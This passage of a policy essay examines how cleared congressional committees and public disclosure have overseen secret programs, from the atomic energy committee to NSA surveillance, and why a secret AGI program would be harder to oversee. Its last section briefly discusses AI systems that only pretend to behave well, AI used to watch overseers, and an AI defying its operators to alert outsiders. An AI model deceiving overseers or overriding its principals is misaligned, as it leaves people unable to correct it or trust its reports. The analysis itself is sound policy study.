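Being well informed did not necessarily make committee members skeptical. Green and Rosenthal traced much of the committee's strength to its "positive sense of mission," a shared belief that the country should have more nuclear weapons, more nuclear submarines and commercial nuclear power. Members defended the AEC's budget against the House Appropriations Committee and authorized projects the president opposed. The committee's hearings also helped encourage civilian uses of atomic energy, according to *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a Stanford University library's description of its records.

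Representative Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that the committee and the AEC had only a "shadowy and blurred" understanding of who decided what. An overseer who helps make a decision will find it awkward to investigate that decision later.

Concentrating knowledge in the joint committee also left other members of Congress less informed. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he didn't know how many atomic weapons the country had, or where they were, until he joined the joint committee in 1971. He was then shocked by how close the joint committee was to the agencies, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

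Most senators and representatives had little interest in atomic energy and voted as the committee advised. They usually had a single bill to consider, because the committee had already settled its differences with the executive branch in private. Green and Rosenthal nevertheless thought the country benefited, because without the committee it would almost certainly have spent less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. This is a good argument for the committee as a sponsor, but it doesn't show that the committee judged the program's risks well.

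### Fallout

Fallout was a fair test of the committee's judgment because its members were entitled to AEC data that the people affected had no right to see. In 1951 the AEC began exploding nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada. The wind carried radioactive dust over ranches and small towns to the east, and in May 1953 a test code-named Harry contaminated St. George, Utah. Thousands of sheep died that spring. The AEC denied that radiation had killed them, and the ranchers sued and lost.

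In March 1954 an accident in the Pacific brought radioactive fallout to the world's attention. Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The accident was difficult to keep secret once the sick fishermen had reached port in Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission published a general account of the dangers of fallout almost a year after the test.

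In 1957 Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the joint committee, chaired several days of public hearings on fallout. Scientists from inside and outside the government disagreed in front of reporters about how dangerous small doses of radiation were, and Holifield concluded that the AEC had been playing the danger down. These hearings were among the committee's best work, and they show that a cleared committee can inform the public when it wants to. But they came more than six years after the Nevada tests began and three years after Castle Bravo, when outside scientists were already warning about fallout, and the committee went on supporting the tests.

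Other parts of Congress were later much harsher on the AEC. In 1980, three years after Congress abolished the joint committee, a House commerce subcommittee concluded in *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs* that the AEC had put its testing program ahead of the health of people living downwind. Congress also ordered a study of radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests. The National Cancer Institute finished it in 1997 and reported that the iodine had reached people across all 48 contiguous states, mostly through milk. The joint committee could have asked for such a study in the 1950s, when parents could still have switched their children away from contaminated milk.

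### Experiments on people

The government also exposed some people to radiation on purpose. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so they could protect workers who handled the metal. With one possible exception, the patients had not consented.

In April 1947 an AEC official ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The official did not cite a risk of helping an enemy. Today's rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment would have been hard to enforce in this case, because the people with a reason to complain did not know what had happened to them.

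In 1986 a House subcommittee under Edward Markey published a report on 31 human radiation experiments, but it attracted little attention. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome of The Albuquerque Tribune named several of the patients who had been injected with plutonium and described their lives. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began releasing records the next month, and in January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate.

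The advisory committee reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most had used small tracer doses unlikely to harm anyone, and researchers had published many of the experiments in scientific journals. But the committee found that officials had kept some information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits when national security was not at stake. The patients and their families had therefore lost the chance to seek medical care or compensation.

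It is unclear how much the joint committee knew about the plutonium injections. It had about 30 years and every legal power it needed to find out, including the strongest right to information that Congress has ever given a committee. If the AEC never told its members, the committee failed to uncover a serious abuse despite those powers. If some members did know, they did not tell the patients. In either case, the full account depended on a reporter with a list of names.

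### Why Congress abolished the committee

By the early 1970s the public was worried about reactor accidents and nuclear waste, and critics argued that the AEC could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Some members of the joint committee had begun to share these doubts. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work between the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulated reactors, and a separate research agency. That October the House gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy, ending the joint committee's monopoly.

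The joint committee then faced the same criticism. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Activists in both parties complained that it listened only to the industry and had neglected the spread of nuclear technology to other countries. In January 1977 the House Democrats stripped it of its power over legislation, and that August both chambers voted to abolish it, effective September 20. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2258, its remaining role passed to whichever House and Senate committees had jurisdiction over the subject.

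Critics objected to the committee's goals, and its access to secrets did not address that objection. The House and Senate had meanwhile copied the committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" into the charters of their new intelligence committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed reviving the whole model for intelligence oversight, but Congress declined.

The Congressional Research Service doubted that Congress could re-create the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and its reasons would apply equally to the joint committee on AGI that some reformers now propose. One of the atomic energy committee's main powers was blocking executive decisions by a resolution that the president had no chance to veto, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not do this. The committee also never had to work while different parties controlled the House and the Senate.

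## What changed when secret programs became public

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to every atomic secret, but it was a newspaper reporter who identified the patients government doctors had injected with plutonium. One case can't show whether publicity generally achieves more than oversight by people with clearances. Three government programs begun after September 11, 2001 allow a closer comparison, because outsiders now know roughly when cleared members of Congress learned of each one and when the public did.

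### Three programs before and after exposure

| Program | First cleared members told | How the public learned | What changed before exposure | What changed after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless surveillance (Stellar Wind) | October 25, 2001 | New York Times article, December 16, 2005 | In March 2004 President Bush stopped or modified some activities after Justice Department lawyers objected. That July the surveillance court began approving the bulk collection of internet records | A federal judge ruled the wiretapping unlawful in 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case in 2007. Bush put the program under court orders in January 2007, and Congress legalized much of it in 2008 |
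| CIA detention | September 2002 | Washington Post article on secret prisons, November 2005. Bush confirmed them in September 2006 | The CIA last waterboarded a prisoner in March 2003. Its director suspended the harsh methods for a time in 2004, after the inspector general's report | Congress narrowed the war crimes law for interrogators in 2006. President Obama ordered the prisons closed in 2009. In 2015 Congress limited all agencies to the methods in the Army's manual |
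| Bulk telephone records | Presumably October 2001, as part of Stellar Wind | Guardian article based on Edward Snowden's documents, June 5, 2013 | The surveillance court began approving the collection in May 2006 and restricted searches for six months in 2009 | An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorize the program. Congress voted to end it in June 2015 |

As far as the public record shows, the changes in the fourth column came from lawyers, an inspector general and judges, and none came from the members of Congress who attended the early briefings. In January 2009, for example, the Justice Department told the surveillance court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new telephone records with a list of about 18,000 numbers, only about a tenth of which met the court's standard of suspicion. From March to September, the court made the agency get permission for nearly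 every search. Here a cleared overseer did correct a violation, but the violation had begun almost three years earlier, when the court first approved the program.

Not every change in the fifth column restrained a program. Once Congress could openly debate the warrantless surveillance, it wrote much of it into law and gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped. Some of the changes also had other causes. Photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib, an American military prison in Iraq, appeared in 2004, and Congress was already working on a ban on cruel treatment of prisoners in response when the Post revealed the CIA's prisons. Obama closed the prisons after winning an election. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study concluded that the detention program had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, declining cooperation from other countries, and legal and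 oversight concerns.

The telephone program offers better evidence that publication itself mattered, because Congress renewed the law in 2011 and reversed itself after Snowden's leak.

### How publication produced the changes

Publicity first affected the telephone program by making a provider uneasy. According to a draft history by the NSA's inspector general, the provider had been handing over records on the president's authority, but after the Times article of December 2005 it wanted a court order requiring it to do so. The government then applied to the surveillance court, which issued its first order for the records in May 2006.

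Publication also let people show that they had a right to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the 2008 surveillance law by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who had sued could not prove that the government was intercepting their communications. The first document Snowden leaked was a court order requiring part of Verizon to hand over call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a customer, sued within a week. In 2015 an appeals court accepted that the organization had a right to sue because the government had collected its records, and it ruled against the program.

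An earlier newspaper article without official confirmation had achieved much less. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans. That July, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a suit against AT&T because the government would neither confirm nor deny the collection, so the plaintiffs couldn't prove that it affected them. The program continued for another nine years. Snowden's documents, published in 2013, were much harder to deny, and the government soon confirmed the program.

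*The Agency and the Hill*, L. Britt Snider's history of the CIA's relations with Congress, published by the CIA, describes how the agency secretly paid for American student groups' foreign activities from the early 1950s. The magazine Ramparts exposed the payments in February 1967. President Johnson ordered a review within two days, and by the end of the year he had required the CIA to stop secretly funding American educational and voluntary organizations.

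The CIA's war in Laos makes it harder to argue that Congress only needed more briefings. From 1962 the agency supplied and directed Laotian forces fighting the country's communists. Its overseers in Congress approved the money, and more than 50 senators received some information over the years. Congress did not cap spending in Laos until 1971, after public support for the Vietnam War had weakened. Senator Stuart Symington, whom the CIA had briefed for years and taken to Laos, then publicly called the Laos operation "a secret war".

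### The USA FREEDOM Act

Congress replaced the telephone program with the USA FREEDOM Act, which the House passed by 338 votes to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32. President Obama signed it on June 2, 2015. The act banned bulk collection under section 215 and several related powers by requiring the government to name a specific person, account or other search term. Telephone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could get a suspect's contacts and those contacts' contacts with a court order.

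The act also made the surveillance court less secret. The government had to declassify the court's significant legal opinions or publish summaries of them. The court, which had usually heard only from the government, had to bring in an outside lawyer for new and important questions unless it found this inappropriate.

The NSA had trouble running the new system. In 2018 it deleted all the call records it had collected since 2015 because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It soon stopped using the program, and Congress let the authority expire in March 2020. Lawmakers knew by then that four years of collection had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. They could discuss those figures openly because a board with security clearances had just published them.

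### A cleared board that published its findings

That board was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small executive-branch agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. By law it has five members, no more than three from one party, and they can read classified files. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. Its chairman took office on May 29, 2013, a week before the first Snowden article.

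A week after that article, 13 senators from both parties asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for an unclassified report, so that the public and Congress could have "a long overdue debate". The Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) appeared the following January. The Board's members had read secret court opinions and inspector general reports, watched the NSA demonstrate the database, and heard from outside lawyers and technologists at two public events. Officials checked the report for classified information, but the Board wrote that their review changed none of its analysis.

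After Snowden's leak, the intelligence agencies had defended their programs with a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which either the telephone records or a separate program had "contributed to a success story". The Board found that only 12 of these cases had involved the telephone records. It sorted those 12 by how the records had helped, counting some cases more than once.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
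|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Helped discover a terrorist plot | 0 |
| Helped disrupt a terrorist plot | 0 |

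In nearly all of the seven cases in the first row, the FBI had obtained the same information independently. The unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. After the leak, Moalin learned from an official's public testimony that the NSA's records had played a part in his case. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the collection had been illegal.

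Three of the five members concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program and that it should end. The Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) called this the sharpest official criticism of the program so far. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed and published their own statements, so readers could compare both sides. Less than three weeks later, on February 12, 2014, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the Board at an open hearing.

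The Board could see the classified files, so it didn't need Snowden's leak to learn how the telephone program worked. But before the leak its members had prioritized a different surveillance program, and the telephone study became their first comprehensive review of any program. The Board also noticed that nearly all the government's official disclosures since the leak concerned programs that had already leaked.

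The Church Committee had published its classified research in a similar way in 1975. Its 62-page study of covert action in Chile drew on Top Secret CIA records. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Church said the committee took this unusual step because it believed Americans "must know and be able to judge" what their government had done in Chile.

### The Privacy Board in 2026

The Privacy Board now has one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, one of whom had already planned to leave. The Board needs three members for a quorum. According to The Record, it cannot open or close projects without a quorum, but its staff can continue work that members had already approved. The Board also lost its quorum in 2017, and emails obtained by The Intercept (2017) show that members hurried to finish a classified report on the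 CIA before that happened.

Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. It then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire officials of independent agencies. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) reported that the decision ended those officials' protection. The Board members' lawyer still argues that Congress meant this particular agency to be independent, because it moved the Board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its law. Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reported that argument before the appeals court on November 17.

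The Board's staff has kept publishing reports. A report in April 2026 praised Section 702, the 2008 law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew the law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes civil liberties groups that dismissed the report as one member's work. Senator Ron Wyden described it as a call for "more warrantless spying on Americans" and said no one should fall for it. The Board replied that members had approved the rules for such staff reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

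Because the report was public, its claims could be compared with other figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) defended the report and stressed that FBI searches for Americans' information had dropped from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 7,400 in 2025. But Nextgov also gave the 2024 figure, 5,518, so searches had risen in 2025. A later staff report listed on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Events and Press* page criticizes the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats for lacking rigor, so the staff can still find fault. But the Board has only one member, so it can't open a new investigation into a program such as secret AGI, and its law directs it mainly toward counterterrorism.

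### Police patrols and fire alarms

One explanation for why cleared overseers so often wait for a newspaper article comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), in which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations by examining a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress writes rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems, complain and seek remedies, and then responds to the complaints.

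McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, in which they respond to complaints, to "police patrols," in which they look for violations themselves. Patrols take up time on agencies that are behaving well, and voters rarely reward a member for finding a violation that bothered nobody. With fire alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, and the member gets credit for helping them.

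Secrecy leaves few people able to raise an alarm. Ranchers in Utah could see their sheep dying, but a telephone customer had no way to notice that the NSA was copying records of her calls. Employees can still complain through an inspector general. Otherwise Congress must patrol for problems itself, which is the kind of oversight it has the least incentive to do.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress is largely responsible for this weakness. Few voters choose a representative for supervising spies well, and intelligence has far fewer organized interest groups than farming does, so members who master the subject gain little at home. Congress has also kept arrangements that weaken its committees, such as limiting how long representatives serve on the House Intelligence Committee. If she is right, the members overseeing a secret AGI program would need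 both access and a reason to spend hundreds of hours on work their voters could not see.

Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor, has focused on what members of Congress can do with the information they receive. In *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (2008), she treated small briefings as "funnels" that could reasonably carry secrets to a few legislators first, but she argued that the existing ones give those few no workable way to bring in more of their colleagues. Jay Rockefeller's letter to Cheney is a good example.

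Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, argued in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that however diligent overseers are, the public can't tell whether they are checking the executive branch or covering for it if they also work in secret. Leaks can expose abuses that the official checks miss, but leakers and reporters are unelected and may have bad motives or incomplete information. Sagar would therefore excuse a leak only if it gives clear evidence of wrongdoing, does no disproportionate harm to security and discloses no more than necessary. He would also expect the leaker to come forward. Nobody can enforce these conditions before publication, which is why he calls state secrecy a dilemma.

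*From consensus to fracture*, a study of nearly 3,700 congressional speeches from 1981 to 1983, provides some quantitative evidence of the role of publicity. It examined the Reagan administration's secret support for the contras, the rebels in Nicaragua. Officials had told the intelligence committees that the operation was small and mainly meant to stop weapons from reaching El Salvador, but the officials' real aim was to undermine Nicaragua's government. Committee members at first spoke more mildly than other members of Congress. As the operation became public, their language moved toward that of its critics, and later the two groups drew apart again.

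Speeches are an imperfect measure, because committee members may have been blunter in private. In 1982 Congress banned spending to overthrow Nicaragua's government, first in a classified annex and then, that December, in a public law. So the committees were already trying in secret to restrain the operation. The administration later evaded Congress's limits, which led to the Iran-Contra affair.

### Objections that worked in secret

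Outsiders can rarely study a failure of cleared oversight unless somebody exposes it. If members of Congress quietly talked a president out of a bad idea, there might be no article, lawsuit or report about it, so a list of known cases probably exaggerates how often cleared oversight fails. The list also leaves out failures nobody has exposed, and outsiders can't tell whether those outnumber the quiet successes.

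A few apparent successes have come to light. According to Snider's history, in 1968 the leaders of the Senate and House appropriations subcommittees cut off CIA funds for a program in the South Vietnamese countryside that the Johnson administration wanted to expand. The CIA's own historical work supports this account. But the leaders were worried about the demands on the agency's resources, and they left the Pentagon to decide whether to continue the program.

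In 1983 American newspapers reported that the Reagan administration had dropped a CIA plan to overthrow Desi Bouterse, the military ruler of Suriname, after the intelligence committees objected. The government didn't publish a record of the committees' objections at the time, so the reported reason rested mainly on unnamed sources. George Shultz, then secretary of state, described a Suriname plan in his memoirs and made clear he had thought it absurd. There is therefore good evidence that a plan existed, but it is hard to know whether the committees or the cabinet stopped it.

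The evidence about Iraq is more contradictory. Time magazine reported in October 2004 that Bush had approved secret help for Iraqi candidates friendly to the United States, and that the administration had scaled back the plan after Nancy Pelosi raised strong objections with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. In 2007 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that Bush had withdrawn the finding after they spoke. But Seymour Hersh had reported in The New Yorker in 2005 that the administration went ahead anyway, using retired intelligence officers and money that Congress had not appropriated. The White House denied secretly helping individual candidates. If Hersh was right, the administration responded to Pelosi's objection by hiding the operation from her.

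Snowden's documents revealed another possible success for classified oversight. The NSA had also been collecting records of Americans' email in bulk, and it stopped in 2011. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall said in 2013 that they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that the program worked, and that officials could not provide any. The government said it ended the program for operational and resource reasons. Both explanations could be true. Without the leak, the public would not have known about the program or the senators' efforts.

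The same problem affects arguments that the committees never act. An essay reposted by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights says there is no evidence that the committees ever used their powers to stop or seriously change the CIA's program to arm Syrian rebels. However, the Washington Post reported in June 2015 that the House Intelligence Committee had voted unanimously to cut the program's funds by as much as 20 percent. The proposed cut was modest and may not have taken effect, but it shows how easily outsiders can miss objections raised in closed session.

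In Suriname and Iraq, members of Congress reportedly objected before the operation began, but they heard about the warrantless surveillance and the CIA's interrogations only after both had started. Too few cases are known to establish a rule, and an early objection can also fail. In 1961, Senator William Fulbright wrote to President Kennedy to oppose the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and repeated his misgivings at a meeting that April, but Kennedy went ahead days later.

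### The harms attributed to disclosure

Officials had warned the New York Times that revealing the warrantless wiretapping would help terrorists, and the paper held its story for more than a year. When the article appeared, Bush called the leak "shameful". Suspects may well have become more careful on the phone. But officials have never publicly identified an attack or a lost source that resulted from the disclosure, and many terrorists would already have assumed that the United States was trying to listen.

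The harm from disclosure is better documented for the CIA's prisons. After the Post's article, one country hosting a prison demanded that the CIA close it, and others became less willing to help. The Senate study treats this as a cause of the program's end. From the CIA's point of view, it was a serious loss, since partners who cannot trust American secrecy may refuse to cooperate in other ways. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Poland, Lithuania and Romania for hosting prisons. People who thought the prisons illegal would count those rulings as a benefit of disclosure.

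Before the Senate committee published its summary in December 2014, officials predicted that publication would lead to violence against Americans abroad, and embassies increased their security. No wave of attacks followed.

The dispute over Snowden is harder to settle because he copied far more than the telephone order. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that he had done "tremendous damage" and that most of the documents he took concerned defense programs with no bearing on Americans' privacy. The committee blacked out much of its evidence. The journalist Barton Gellman, who had received documents from Snowden, argued that the committee had made factual errors about Snowden. Exposing the telephone program probably did little harm by itself, since the Privacy Board had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United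 States. Exposing methods for spying on foreign governments could have done much more harm.

In a 2026 report, the Board's staff suggested a slower kind of harm. FBI searches had declined, and the staff warned that this might reflect reluctance among agents, who could then miss a real threat. That could happen, but Congress also wanted fewer searches after the FBI admitted it had improperly searched for people involved in the January 6 riot and for racial justice protesters.

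Agencies are at a disadvantage in these arguments because describing a loss in detail can make it worse, and a spy who stops reporting may have stopped for many reasons. Cleared overseers can examine such claims when the public can't. The Privacy Board examined claims about the value of the telephone records, and a similar body could publish a count of the sources, partners and methods that an agency says it has lost.

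## What is harder to oversee in an AGI program

The Privacy Board could check the NSA's claims about the telephone program because ordinary case files showed how investigators had learned each fact. The most important claims about an AGI program would be about how a new system will behave, which no file would show and even the system's builders might not know.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, calls this problem the "double black box", which is also the title of her 2025 book. The outer box is classification, which hides decisions from the public and from most officials. The inner box is the AI system, whose designers usually can't trace how it reached a conclusion because no single weight means "this man is a terrorist". When an agency relies on AI for a secret decision,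 even the insiders who see the decision can't fully explain it.

In her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, which predates the book, Deeks names four aims of oversight: officials should obey the law, make good decisions, answer for their mistakes and give reasons for what they do. AI makes each harder to achieve. Suppose a secret system recommends a missile strike that kills the wrong people. Overseers would have to work out whether using the system was lawful and how reliable its predictions were. The commander could blame the engineers, who could blame the data. Officials can already withhold their reasons as classified, and here they could also truthfully say that they don't know why the system chose that target.

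Deeks considers Congress the most powerful check, but she says in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book, that it is too short of resources and too divided to regulate AI easily. Drawing on the book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, writes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) that members may not learn that AI helped write an intelligence report, or what made an AI-guided weapon fail. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Many members may also be reluctant to slow the work, since both parties see AI as a contest with China.

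Deeks expects less of the courts. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026) describes a March 2026 lecture in which she noted that judges must wait for somebody to bring a case and usually defer to the executive branch on national security. The secret surveillance court is a partial exception, because it could ask how an AI tool produced the evidence behind a wiretap application.

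Government lawyers have more chances to object, but Deeks worries that agencies will consult them only after buying a system, when they can do little except "cleanup duty". Lawyers also struggle to trace the data behind a system that a contractor trained. She suspects that power will shift toward the agencies that use the riskiest AI, such as the Pentagon and the CIA, and away from the Treasury, Justice and State departments, though she calls this a hypothesis and says she has no direct evidence for it. Inspectors general would have to get past both the program's secrecy and the AI's opacity in a single investigation. Their right to records gets them past the secrecy, but an agency can't give them an explanation of the AI's behavior that nobody has.

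Some of Deeks's readers doubt that AI is so different. Rozenshtein argued that people are black boxes too, since they often give false reasons for their actions without realizing it, and that an engineer can train a system more directly than a manager can train an employee. Deeks replied that Congress can call the treasury secretary as a witness and keep asking questions, which may be harder to do with an AI system. At a September 2025 discussion covered in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, Martin Lederman of Georgetown University asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the sensitive techniques that intelligence agencies already use. It might not if overseers could assume it was accurate, but with a new AGI system they would still be trying to find out whether it was.

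Faiza Patel accepts the diagnosis but doubts some of the remedies. The reporting rules for covert action assume that officials take separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. She also asks whether members of Congress and their staffs could evaluate the information if they got it. Her doubt about expertise applies to both building and using AGI. Her doubt about the reporting rules applies more to using it, because development has a few large steps that a program could report, such as starting a bigger training run or giving a model access to outside networks.

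Deeks assumed in the book that AGI was not imminent. When Rozenshtein asked what would follow if she was wrong, she said the problem would be similar but "more magnified".

### Technical claims that few cleared people could judge

Overseers of an AGI program would have no equivalent of a missile's flight test to show whether the system was safe. In an April 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that SpaceX's engineers can simulate a launch with well-understood laws of physics, and their largest rocket still kept blowing up. AI researchers have no comparable laws to predict what goals a system will acquire in training, and they can't reliably measure those goals afterwards.

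The program's leaders would have to make decisions anyway. Kokotajlo lists some they might face, such as whether a well-behaved system is only pretending, and whether to spend time and money on a redesign that might let people read its thoughts but would make it less capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects and supports a government project, imagines a similar choice in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. In his scenario, the safety measurements look ambiguous and a three-month delay before the next training run might clear them up, but an intelligence report says that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

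Members of Congress would rely on the program for their information, hearing about the measurements from its scientists and about China from its security officials. To check either account, they would need a cleared independent expert with permission to examine the model. Kokotajlo expects the White House to admit few such experts because each could leak. A committee could therefore accept a claim that most researchers outside the program would reject, without either group learning of the disagreement.

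Members of Congress without technical training could still have some influence. Deeks suggests that if they regularly ask why a system made a recommendation, officials will have a reason to obtain systems that can explain themselves. Congress could also withhold money until a system reached a required level of accuracy. But she warns that making a system easier to explain tends, as she understands it, to make it less effective, and that a system may make up its explanation. A committee that insisted on explanations might therefore get false ones that it found convincing.

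### What could change between briefings

While the warrantless surveillance program was secret, officials briefed members of Congress on it about every three months. Intelligence agencies must now brief Congress on their most restricted programs at least twice a year. Those intervals suit a program that changes slowly.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave a longer doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80 percent success rate. The table applies both rates to some of the intervals in American oversight.

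| Interval | Growth in task length at 89 days per doubling | Growth at 4.2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days, the legal limit for sending an urgent complaint to Congress | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months, the usual gap between briefings on Stellar Wind | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months, the longest usual gap between briefings on a controlled access program | 4.1 times | 2.7 times |
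| 8 months, roughly the delay in delivering the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard | 6.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 year, the gap between the Pentagon's old annual reports | 17 times | 7.2 times |

These figures measure task length, not danger, and they depend on the trend continuing. The measurements are also becoming less dependable. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, and in May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. An overseer who asked how fast a secret program was moving might find that nobody had a good estimate.

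Sudden jumps in capability would be harder to oversee than a steady trend, which would at least let a briefer forecast the next quarter. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve completely. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.5 percent when the test was released in March. The foundation verified a score of 30 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 percent for that model in September. A committee briefed only in late March and late September would have heard first that AI could do almost none of this, and then that it could do well over half. These scores are for different companies' models, so any one program might advance less abruptly.

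Oversight is also harder when important decisions fall between briefings. Aschenbrenner expects a year in which the situation shifts "extremely rapidly every week". If the program's leaders decided against his three-month delay two weeks after a quarterly briefing, members of Congress would not hear of it for about ten weeks, when the training run might be over.

### Fewer employees who could report a problem

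The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 workers, and more than 3,000 people eventually had access to Stellar Wind. Aschenbrenner expects the core research team of a government AGI project to have a few hundred people, and Kokotajlo thinks a few dozen would be responsible for judging whether the newest systems were trustworthy. Google employees publicly opposed Dragonfly, a search engine designed to satisfy Chinese censors, and Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo contrasts AGI with these projects because it could do much of the research itself, so its developers would need fewer people who might object.

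Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind those figures, which is a reason for outsiders to treat them with caution.

The fewer people who know about a serious violation, the less likely it is that anyone will report it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 3,000 people knew, somebody would almost certainly come forward. The chance would be about 95 percent with 300 people and about 26 percent with 30. The actual chances would differ, because real employees influence one another and a small team may contain someone unusually brave.

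Security measures would discourage the remaining employees from reporting concerns. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a SCIF and "reduced freedom to leave". Each would make it harder for a spy to steal the weights and for a worried engineer to talk to an inspector general unnoticed. Kokotajlo notes that a company's security team would want to use the AI to work out which employees might be leaking.

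An AI system that replaced an employee could in principle report wrongdoing itself. Kokotajlo lists this as an open question, including whether it should defy its instructions and alert the public or the government if its operators had become corrupt. The operators would decide how to train it, and therefore whether it could report them.

### Power over the overseers

The CIA searched the Senate Intelligence Committee's computer files in 2014, and an inspector general caught the five employees involved. An agency with AGI could watch its overseers continuously and with far fewer people. Virginia Law Weekly reported that Rozenshtein, at a discussion of Deeks's book, said a president could use AI to check whether workers throughout the executive branch, which includes inspectors general, were following his priorities, and to act before the other branches could react. He warned that, without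 safeguards, AI would "make the unitary executive true not just in theory, but in practice", referring to the legal theory that the president controls the entire executive branch.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report from the AI security firm Gladstone AI, supports a national effort but warns that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this."

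Officials could misuse such power without planning a coup. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear a trial over earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid one. Officials could also use the system to prepare testimony, predict which members would object and draft replies to every question, while the committee relied on a handful of cleared staff. All of this depends on abilities that no system had publicly shown by late 2026, but overseers would need to act before a system acquired them.

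### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Kokotajlo concludes that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. In April 2025 he guessed that AI companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would keep their system secret for longer while they used it to build stronger ones, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and attempts to shut them down.

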